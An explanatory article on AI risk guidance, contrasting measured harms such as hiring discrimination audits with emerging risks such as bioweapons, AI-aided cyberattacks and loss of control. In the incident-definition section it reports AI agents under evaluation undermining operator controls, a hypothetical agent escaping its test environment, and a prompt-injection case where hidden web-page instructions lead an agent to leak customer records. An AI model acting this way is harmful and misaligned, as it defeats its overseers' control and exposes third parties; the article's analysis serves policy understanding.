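# Guidance on existing AI harms compared with guidance on potential and emerging AI risks

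## What AI risk guidance is and who writes it

AI risk guidance consists of the laws, technical standards, official advice and company policies that tell organisations how to find, judge and reduce the harm that artificial intelligence may do. Some of it covers harm that people have already suffered and that investigators can count, such as discrimination in hiring. Other guidance covers harm for which the evidence consists wholly or partly of tests, expert judgement and argument, such as help with biological weapons. Both kinds share a vocabulary and much of their procedure, but what an organisation knows when it makes a decision often differs greatly between them, as two invented cases show.

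An employer buys software that scores job applications. After a year, a recruiter notices that the software has rejected several people who clearly met the requirements, and that many of them are over fifty. The employer still has the applications and scores, so it can find out within weeks roughly how bad the problem is. It can drop the tool, re-read the rejected applications, demand a corrected version from the seller, or keep the tool and have a person confirm every rejection, all of which cost money.

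A second company is about to release a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Specialists who tested it report that some of its answers might help a person with little training make a weapon. Nobody has made one, and they disagree about how much the answers add to what a determined person could find in a library. The company can delay the release, train the model to refuse, restrict access, or go ahead. It may never learn whether it chose well, because the absence of an attack could mean either that the safeguard worked or that nobody tried.

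### Harm, risk, hazard and incident

Harm here means damage to people, organisations, society or the environment. Risk is harm that may happen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards and has no regulatory powers, provides the standard American definition. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a function of the magnitude of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that the event will occur.

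The simplest such function is multiplication, though NIST does not require it. To use made-up numbers, suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 per cent of 10,000 qualified applicants a year. That is 200 people, and next year's figure will probably be similar. Now suppose that an attack with the weapon would kill 10,000 people. If the model raises the yearly chance of such an attack by one in a million, the expected toll is one death per century. If it raises the chance by one in a thousand, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. The expected toll therefore varies a thousandfold depending on a probability that nobody can calculate from past cases, and the weapon's place in any ranking of risks varies with it. NIST warns that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or that it is low.

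A hazard is an event or condition that could lead to harm, and an incident is an event in which harm occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, proposed definitions along these lines in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). Its commentary, *Name it to tame it*, lists four kinds of harm that make an event an incident:

- injury or harm to people's health;
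- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool falls under the third. The weapon case is a hazard at most, since the OECD defines hazards as events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

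*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws the boundary elsewhere. It counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. If someone followed the model's instructions but failed to cause harm, one register could record an incident and another a hazard. Anyone comparing counts of AI incidents first has to check how each register defines them.

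Severity also depends on more than the number of people affected. The OECD commentary includes whether a harm can recur or be reversed. An employer can reopen a job application, at least if it acts soon, but death is irreversible, which is one reason to spend more on preventing a lethal event than its estimated probability alone would suggest.

A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, having a person review each rejection makes it less likely that a qualified applicant is rejected. A right of appeal reduces the harm an error does to the applicant without changing how often errors occur.

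### The risk-management cycle

Most guidance describes a repeating cycle of identifying risks, measuring them, deciding how to respond, and monitoring the results. NIST calls its versions of these steps Map, Measure and Manage, with monitoring included in the last two. It adds a fourth function, Govern, for the policies and responsibilities that support the other three.

At the identification step, an organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. It then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST lists the inputs: expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and other data. The employer can draw on all of these. The model's developer can describe expected use and consult outsiders, but it has no past weapon of this kind to study,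 so it has to produce most of its evidence itself through tests and structured expert judgement.

The next step is to measure the risks. The employer can compare rejection rates between groups and have recruiters check a sample of files. The developer can compare what people achieve with and without the model, but only on harmless stand-ins for the real task. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks in real-world operation. It tells organisations to document risks they cannot adequately measure and to consider other ways of tracking them. The framework therefore covers the weapon case but provides no method for quantifying the risk.

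The next step is to treat the risk, for which NIST gives four options: mitigate it, transfer it (through insurance or a contract, for example), avoid it by not building or using the system, or accept it. NIST wants organisations to document any remaining risk, called residual risk, for the buyers and users who will bear it. People who neither bought nor used the system also bear this risk, such as applicants rejected by hiring software or victims of an attack carried out with a model's help.

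Monitoring then supplies the next round with complaints, errors, appeals and incident reports. A hiring tool produces this evidence daily. For a rare catastrophe, the absence of reports is weak evidence that the risk is low, because several years can pass without an incident even when the risk is high.

NIST does not prescribe risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. It refers organisations to existing law and sector rules or, where these are missing, to their own reasonable judgement. But it does set an upper limit. Where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. An employer can check whether severe harm is occurring, but the specialists in the second case dispute whether a catastrophic risk is "present", and NIST offers no test for it.

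When NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, it left evaluations of effectiveness to later work and did not show that organisations which follow the framework cause less harm. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and is now revising the 2023 text.

### Who writes the guidance, and with what force

Legislators can create legal duties and set penalties for breaching them. The EU AI Act is the most prominent example, and its duties depend on the type of system and the organisation's role. Regulators enforce such laws and publish advice on how they interpret them. This advice is usually not law, but companies have reason to follow it because regulators decide whom to investigate.

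Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical and managerial norms that organisations adopt by choice. NIST likewise describes its framework as voluntary, and a company does not break the law merely by not adopting it.

In practice, organisations often come under legal or commercial pressure to follow voluntary guidance. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a law-firm note on Mondaq, reports that procurement rules now require federal contractors to implement the catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST's older security work. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) observes that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow NIST's resources as more secure and responsible. Both notes come from lawyers who advise companies on compliance, and both concern cybersecurity, where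 NIST has a longer record than in AI. They show only that it is plausible AI guidance will go the same way.

Government AI institutes are newer. Their technical staff test models and develop testing methods. The American institute, CAISI, is part of NIST. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the models could do. CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with the companies.

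The institute also issued voluntary guidance with two US security agencies. It sets out ten practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also explains that a recent executive order directs US executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase in their documents does not necessarily mean a machine more intelligent than people.

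International bodies and expert panels define common terms and review the evidence. OECD experts and government delegates spent more than 18 months on the organization's definitions. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI. Neither the definitions nor the report creates a legal duty, though a legislature may borrow their wording.

Finally, companies write rules for themselves. A developer's policy may be more technically detailed than any statute because the developer's staff know the model. But the company can usually rewrite its policy, and outsiders have little recourse unless a law, a contract or a public promise gives them some.

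Most of these texts divide the work between developers, who build a model or system, and deployers, who put it to use. In the hiring case, the seller is the developer and the employer is the deployer. NIST notes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, while deployers may not realize that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The employer knows its applicants and can change its hiring procedure, but it probably cannot inspect the training data. In the weapon case, the developer controls nearly everything that matters because it trains the model and decides who gets access.

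Some scholars object that both roles belong to firms with an interest in the outcome. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, criticises frameworks that let developers and deployers assess their own systems, because companies lack independence and often lack the expertise to recognise harm where people use AI. It also reports the opposing view that no other arrangement is realistic because governments have too little expertise and money. The essay proposes bringing outside experts into the assessments while keeping the firms involved. The objection applies to both cases, but a rejected applicant can at least complain to a regulator or a court, whereas outsiders may never learn of a worrying test result unless the developer discloses it.

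### How two bodies of guidance arose

The older body of guidance grew out of work on fairness and data protection in the 2010s, as employers, courts and public agencies adopted automated decisions. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The issuers included the data-protection authorities of France, Norway, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 sets and privacy in 47. Some documents in the collection reflected worry about more powerful systems, including OpenAI's charter and a report on malicious uses of AI. Governments took up that concern jointly in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held a summit at Bletchley Park on the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose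 models of their time. The United States used the occasion to announce its AI institute, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023).

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a political statement that creates no legal duties. The signatories said that governments need to address fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection, among other matters, and called these critically important. They also warned that misuse or loss of control of frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

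The declaration's wording only partly supports the claim that governments gave both concerns equal standing, though some cite it as proof. The agenda at its end, which promises shared research, safety testing and national policies, is for frontier risk. For the older concerns, the signatories welcomed work already under way elsewhere. This fit the summit's purpose, but it meant that much of the new public money and staff went to institutes whose first task was to test advanced models.

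Work on existing harms and work on emerging risks were never completely divided. In 2024, NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations alongside its institute. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that the agency's 2026 plan to reorganise the consortium included one task group on bias and limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security.

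## What counts as an existing harm, an emerging risk and a potential risk

An existing harm is damage that someone has documented in real use of AI, such as a hiring tool unlawfully rejecting older applicants. An emerging risk grows as AI models gain new capabilities, and the evidence for it is partial but may include some documented cases. A potential risk has no documented case in real use, and the evidence for it comes from experiments, forecasts or reasoning.

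Organisations that write guidance do not share these definitions. Some sort risks by the evidence available, some by the capabilities involved, and some ask only whether a particular event caused harm. One document can therefore cover a risk that another leaves out, and a company that relies on a single document gets no advice on the risks that document omits.

### How NIST chose the risks in its generative AI profile

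NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary companion to the 2023 framework, deals with systems that generate text, images, sound and other content. Most people call it the Generative AI Profile. NIST limited it to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" in July 2024 and left out "speculative risks" that more advanced systems might bring. Within that limit it listed 12 categories:

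1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: easier access to information or design capabilities;
2. confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence;
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm;
4. data privacy: leaks and unauthorised use of personal data;
5. environmental impacts of the computing power that AI needs;
6. harmful bias, and homogenisation, meaning outputs that are too uniform;
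7. human-AI configuration: for example, people relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally entangled with it;
8. information integrity: easier production of disinformation;
9. information security: easier hacking, and new targets for hackers;
10. intellectual property: copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets;
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content, including fake intimate images;
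12. value chain and component integration: data and parts from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly checked.

Weapons come first, but NIST wrote about them largely in the future tense. It reported that in recent studies, language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine does. It concluded that these models did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack, and added that making such a weapon would still require expertise, materials and infrastructure.

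It seems odd to put this risk at the top of a list that excludes speculation. The most likely explanation is that NIST counts studies as evidence even if they found little. Researchers had at least tested whether models help with biological attacks, but they could not test the dangers of systems that nobody had built. On this reading, NIST's criterion is whether anyone has studied a risk, not whether it has harmed anyone.

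Outside groups questioned the list after NIST published a draft in April 2024. In the draft, NIST called the first category "CBRN Information". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected in its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* that this label was both too broad and too narrow. It would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature, but not an AI system that directs laboratory robots to build a pathogen from scratch, because such a system need not give anyone any information. The centre proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead. It also asked NIST to recommend that organisations assess future capabilities as well as current ones, because the small studies done so far could not show what later or more specialised models would add.

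Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, wanted NIST to state the scope of its list of risks. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, they asked which kinds and levels of harm the list covers, whether it includes indirect effects, and whether it looks 12 months, 24 months or further ahead. They also proposed six additions: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, election interference and loss of control. Finally, they wanted NIST to separate risks from risk drivers. Badly cleaned data from a supplier, for example, is a risk driver because it makes some other risk worse but harms nobody directly.

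NIST renamed the first category "CBRN Information or Capabilities", close to what the Johns Hopkins centre had asked for. It kept the supplier category and did not add loss of control or labour automation as categories. It mentioned labour markets only as an example of wider effects, and noted in a footnote that few studies had examined how generative AI affects them. The final text states a scope, but NIST defined it by the evidence available at the time of writing and did not specify a future period for it to cover.

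A scope like this goes out of date as evidence accumulates, and NIST promised to add risks in later versions. It had not done so by mid-2026. NIST's framework page still listed the July 2024 profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) in June, and the profile's publication record, which NIST updated in April, listed no later edition.

The evidence on biological weapons has changed since NIST published its 2024 profile, which still gives its original conclusion. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than finding that the models would help, but those companies were no longer willing to rely on the kind of reassurance NIST had reported.

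NIST has covered newer subjects in separate documents, including a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, a concept note on critical infrastructure and the practices for incidents with AI agents. The 2024 profile alone is therefore a poor guide to what the agency now considers worth managing.

### How the International AI Safety Report chose its risks

Bengio and colleagues used a different criterion in their 2026 edition, which concentrates on emerging risks. They define these as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so a risk can count as emerging whether or not it has already harmed anyone. They write that some of these risks are already materialising with documented harms, while others are more uncertain but could be severe.

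The first edition, published in January 2025, had a wider scope. The 2026 edition dropped subjects such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which correspond to four of NIST's 12 categories. It kept loss of control and effects on the labour market, neither of which has a category in NIST's profile. Both documents deal with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, fake intimate images and unreliable output, but neither has much on both bias and loss of control.

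Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, explains the change in his foreword. He thinks careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and other bodies are assessing the rest. His argument is about where another review would be most useful, and it does not imply that bias is a smaller problem than cyberattacks.

The criterion also fits some of the report's choices about scope better than others. The report covers AI-enabled fraud, although a fraudster can clone a voice with tools well behind the frontier, and it excludes bias even though a new frontier model can have biases that its predecessors lacked. Its scope seems to depend on both the criterion and a judgement about which subjects others already cover.

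For those broader concerns they point readers to a scientific panel at the United Nations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, launched on 1 July 2026, presents findings in seven domains:

- the science of AI, its advances and likely course;
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- implications for security, systems and the environment;
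- human rights, information and democracy;
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

The panel names the environment and human rights but not bias, privacy or copyright, so a reader has to look for those under broader headings. It also goes well beyond present harms. Its central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, is close to the concern of Bengio and colleagues. Bengio is a leading figure in both assessments, and he and Maria Ressa issued the message that accompanied the panel's report. The two assessments overlap a good deal, so it would be a mistake to read one as the review of future risks and the other as the review of present ones. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

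### Classifying events instead of subjects

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

Voice-cloning fraud can be either an incident or a hazard under the OECD scheme. If a fraudster clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to transfer her savings, that is an incident, but if her bank blocks the transfer and the call does her no other harm, it is a hazard. A forecast about a model that nobody has built is neither, because no event has occurred. The scheme therefore works well for a register of events, but it leaves out much of what people mean by potential risk.

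US agencies have since defined a narrower kind of incident, prompted by a series of cases in 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation acted outside their limits, in some cases against outside organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the guidance on agents mentioned earlier, counts significant uninstructed actions that undermine an operator's controls as a control incident, whether or not they affect anyone outside. A near-miss stops short of this but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

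Either scheme can count an event as an incident when the other does not. If an agent gets out of its test environment and operators shut it down before it does any damage, the US agencies would count a control incident, while the OECD would count a hazard at most. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends the attacker a company's customer records, the OECD would count an incident. The US agencies would not count a control incident, because they treat the agent as following instructions, even when those come from an attacker.

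NIST itself uses a wider meaning elsewhere. According to the bulletin NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's report on that workshop covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. (SI stands for "super intelligence".)

The choice of definition also affects whose losses get attention. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by a security company executive, argues that the practices for agent incidents leave victims dangerously exposed. A security company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, a definition that counts incidents affecting nobody outside the operator puts the operator's loss of control at the centre and makes injury to outsiders one factor in judging severity.

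### Four questions that the labels run together

Much of the disagreement comes from using one label to cover whether a harm has happened, whether anyone can measure it, how severe it could be, and whether it depends on new capabilities. These vary independently. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether these harms doubled last year, even though people have clearly suffered them.

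Harm can be hard to measure even when the records are complete. NIST notes in a footnote that calling something a harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse. If a hiring tool passes 40 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of older ones, the baseline could be equal rates or the rates the employer's recruiters produced before they had the tool. If the recruiters used to pass 40 and 25 per cent, the tool has narrowed the gap without closing it. To avoid this dispute, NIST chose examples in which a person ends up worse off than with no AI at all.

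The table gives short answers for six cases. The severity column describes plausible bad outcomes and does not say how likely they are.

| Case | Has it happened? | Can anyone measure it? | How severe could it be? | Does it depend on new capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring or lending | Yes | Often, given good records and an agreed baseline | Lost jobs, homes or income; wide effects if many firms use one tool | No |
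| Voice-clone fraud | Yes | Partly; victims report cases, but totals are uncertain | Ruinous for some victims | The tools already exist, though better ones make fraud easier |
| Cyberattack | Yes, with AI assistance | Partly; AI's contribution is harder to establish than the attack | From stolen data to loss of essential services | Partly; newer models can do more of the work |
| Job loss | Probably, on a disputed scale | Employment, yes; AI's share of a change, with difficulty | Lasting damage to income and health, possibly across whole occupations | Partly; current tools automate some tasks |
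| Biological misuse | No documented attack | Only indirectly, through tests and expert judgement | Mass death | Largely |
| Loss of control | Not in the full sense; agents have escaped some limits | Only warning signs | Possibly global and permanent, though experts disagree | Largely |

Each column divides the six cases differently. Bias and voice-clone fraud have both happened, but only the fraud needed a recent technical advance. Job loss and cyberattacks are both hard to measure because investigators have to work out what would have happened without AI. Biological misuse and loss of control are similar in most columns, but they need different safeguards because a biological attack requires a person who intends it, while loss of control may not.

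Keeping these questions separate helps because they bear on different decisions. If a harm has already happened, there may be victims to compensate and conduct for a regulator to investigate. An organisation can tell whether its safeguard works only if someone can measure the harm. Severity affects how much to spend before the first case occurs. If a risk depends on new capabilities, a developer has reason to repeat its assessment for each new model. A hiring tool, however, can become more biased without any change to the model, because an employer starts using it for a different job.

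The labels make it easy to skip these steps. Someone who hears a risk called "speculative" may conclude that it is unlikely, although the word only describes the evidence. The label "existing" can mislead people into thinking that the harm is well measured and its worst form already known.

### Cyberattack as a risk that changed category

AI-assisted cyberattacks show how a risk can move from one category to another. In 2024 NIST defined the risk by what AI makes easier, including the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. That definition does not require evidence that an AI-assisted attack has taken place. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported more evidence of AI use in real attacks, citing security analyses by AI companies which indicated that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in their operations.

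In those analyses, a company can examine how people use its own service, but it usually cannot see what they do with a competitor's model or with one that runs on their own computers. It also decides which findings to publish. The analyses are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks occur, but they don't reliably measure how many there are.

Even a complete count of incidents involving AI would not show how many would have happened without it. In a hypothetical case, a criminal group breaks into 10 networks a month, then 15 a month after it starts using AI. AI accounts for at most five of those 15 break-ins, because the group may also have improved in other ways. An investigator who finds traces of AI in all 15 could easily attribute them all to AI, which would be at least three times the real effect.

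Guidance has changed along with the evidence. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile of December 2025 has a separate theme for AI-enabled attacks. As Goodwin Procter describe it, companies should prepare for deepfakes aimed at their staff, fraud using generated content, and agents that exploit weaknesses on their own. The draft applies this theme to the six functions of NIST's older cybersecurity framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The last two concern what a company does after an attack gets through, so the draft treats AI-enabled attacks as something companies may have to deal with, not only something developers should test for.

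The record can still be uncertain, as a case from late 2026 shows. According to an opinion column in Mint, an "apparently AI-aided" attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. The attack would count as an incident under the OECD's definition if investigators confirm that AI contributed, even indirectly, and that the outage did a kind of harm on the OECD's list. Without that confirmation, it is a cyberattack with a suspected AI component. The column also quotes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying after the attack that AI had reached the point where it "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". He was describing a future possibility, so he presumably meant harm more serious than the ministry's outage.

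Both descriptions can be accurate, because "cyberattack" covers several different scenarios. AI-assisted intrusion is an existing harm. An attack in which AI systems disable electricity and hospitals across a country for weeks is still a potential risk. A company that treats all cyberattacks as an existing harm might study past intrusions and neglect the larger scenario. If it treats them all as a potential risk, it might spend its budget on exercises and leave known weaknesses open. Classifying each scenario separately avoids both mistakes.

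### Present harms that may add up to a catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and member of the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, raises a harder problem for any division between present harms and future risks. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve what she calls decisive risk, in which a very capable system causes a disaster abruptly. She argues that there is also accumulative risk, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could build up and reinforce one another until a society is too weak to survive a shock it once could have.

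When employers share a screening tool, its errors can shut the same qualified people out of every job. Suppose that five employers use different tools, that each tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and that the errors are unrelated. The chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five instead use the same tool, and it gives each applicant the same score every time, the chance rises to one in ten. Each employer still wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, so an audit of any one of them would find no change, but many more qualified people are rejected by all five.

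NIST calls this kind of shared dependence algorithmic monoculture, and its profile warns of correlated failures when many organisations rely on one model. Murray and colleagues wanted "collective failure" listed as a separate risk, and gave the example of a biased model widely used for hiring. NIST also notes that some risks take effect over long periods, such as the gradual effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. Guidance on existing harms therefore already contains material for an accumulative argument, though none of it describes a catastrophe.

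Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, suggests why such a build-up might escape regulators. He argues that companies adapt to risk-based rules in unexpected ways, although the rules are designed on the assumption that officials can list harms in advance and predict how companies will respond. Companies may redesign a product to fall just below a legal threshold, move a function to another firm, or pass the risk to their users. Compliance then improves on paper while the harm moves to where fewer people are looking. He recommends that regulators map how the organisations involved influence each other, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as they learn.

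Regulators in other fields know this kind of evasion well, so the mechanism is credible. But in his working paper, Paz reasons from the general properties of complex systems and does not measure how much harm has moved. The simulation he proposes as a remedy would be useful only with reliable assumptions about how companies will react, which regulators lack. He also makes a much smaller claim than societal collapse, since his subject is the failure of regulation.

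The main objection to accumulative risk is that societies may repair damage faster than it spreads, so the total may never approach a dangerous level. For example, courts order employers to stop using biased tools, banks learn to recognise cloned voices, and people become more suspicious of what they see online. Supporters can answer that some harms weaken the institutions that do the repairing, since a court or newspaper that people no longer trust is less able to correct the next abuse. Whether societies can repair the damage faster than it spreads is an empirical question, and answering it would require specifying which harms interact, how they interact, and which early signs to watch for.

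The four questions have mixed answers for accumulative risk. The component harms have happened, and people can measure many of them, but the catastrophe they could add up to has not happened, and nobody has an accepted measure of how close it is. It could be extremely severe, and wider use of present systems might be enough to cause it, without any new capability. So an organisation cannot treat a harm as minor merely because it is familiar and each case is small.

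The division of work between expert bodies makes Kasirzadeh's argument harder to test. The International AI Safety Report now covers manipulation and labour markets but not bias and privacy. Testing the argument would require studying all four together, because it depends on how they affect one another.

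## Measuring discrimination in AI systems already in use

Because an employer can check its own records for discrimination in hiring, guidance on this harm can ask for a number.

### From a hiring decision to an impact ratio

The employer first chooses which decision to examine. A tool may discard incomplete applications, score the rest and pick the highest scorers for interview. A disparity at one stage may not show in the final figures if a later stage offsets it, but the people rejected early have still lost their chance of an interview. The employer then chooses which groups to compare. New York City's rules cover sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer worried about bias against applicants over fifty would have to add age to the comparison. For each group, the employer counts the people who applied and the people the tool selected.

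Suppose the tool selected 60 of 200 applicants in one group (30 per cent) and 30 of 150 in another (20 per cent). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the second group's ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had selected 36 people from the second group instead of 30, the ratio would have been 0.8.

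The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. A low ratio does not by itself make a tool unlawful. Under New York State law, for example, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

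The ratio doesn't show what caused the gap, so the employer can compare the groups' rates at each stage and then look at what the tool rewards and penalises. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes two common causes. A model trained on data from a mostly young or male workforce may favour applicants who resemble that workforce. A model that is never given a protected characteristic may still rely on a proxy for it, such as graduation year, postcode or continuous employment.

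Suppose the tool in the example deducts points for gaps in employment, and these gaps are more common in the second group. If the employer finds that the gaps don't predict job performance, it can drop the deduction and measure again. Next year's figures might be 58 of 200 for the first group and 36 of 150 for the second, a ratio of 0.83. The improvement may be partly due to the change in applicants. To separate the two effects, the employer can also run the revised tool on last year's applications.

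### What an impact ratio can miss

When there are few applicants, a single decision can change the ratio considerably. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 people in one group and 3 of 15 in the other, the ratio would again be 0.67, but one more selection in the second group would raise it to 0.89. By the usual significance test, a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 6 of 20 and 3 of 15 about half the time. With 200 and 150 applicants, it would produce a gap that large between the selection rates about one time in thirty.

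New York City lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 13 audit reports and found that employers had omitted 20 per cent of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exclusion avoids misleading figures, but it also means that a tool could reject every Native Hawaiian applicant without the audit showing it.

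Employers often do not know an applicant's group because many people leave the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a result. Their calculation assumes that all *x* applicants of unknown background belong to one group, which also has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected. The group's selection rate then lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*), if the tool selected none of the unknown applicants, and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), if it selected them all. In the example, 50 unknown applicants would put the second group's rate between 30/200 and 80/200, or 15 and 40 per cent. The ratio of that rate to the first group's 30 per cent could be anything from 0.5 to 1.33.

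That is an extreme assumption, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. On this assumption, 70 per cent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. Eighty-three per cent of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants.

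An auditor can also calculate the ratio at a cutoff that doesn't affect who gets the job. For tools that only produce scores, New York City's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them come from the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

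Equal selection rates can also conflict with other ideas of fairness. Suppose that 100 of the 200 applicants in the first group are qualified, and 50 of the 150 in the second. A new tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group, so qualified applicants have the same chance in either group. It selects 80 + 10 = 90 people from the first group and 40 + 10 = 50 from the second. The selection rates are 45 and 33 per cent, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the four-fifths test. The share of selected people who are qualified also differs, at 89 per cent in the first group and 80 per cent in the second.

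The employer could equalise the selection rates by taking fewer people from the first group or more from the second, but then equally qualified applicants would no longer have equal chances. This conflict arises whenever the groups differ in their share of qualified people and the tool identifies qualified people better than random selection would. Someone has to decide which measure matters most and who counts as qualified. If managers' past ratings are used to decide who is qualified, they may contain the prejudice that the audit is meant to find.

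### New York City's law on hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, including the impact ratios, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

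The law sets no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has told employers that they need not act on an audit's results, so the employer in the first example could publish its result of 0.67 every year and still comply. Lawmakers relied on publicity instead. They expected that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that the risk of a federal investigation would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

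Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two firms use the same software, only one may need an audit because they give its score different weight.

To find out how employers had responded, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

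The 95 per cent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that the law does not cover the one they use. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. The sample came largely from firms that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it is a weaker guide to warehouse or retail jobs.

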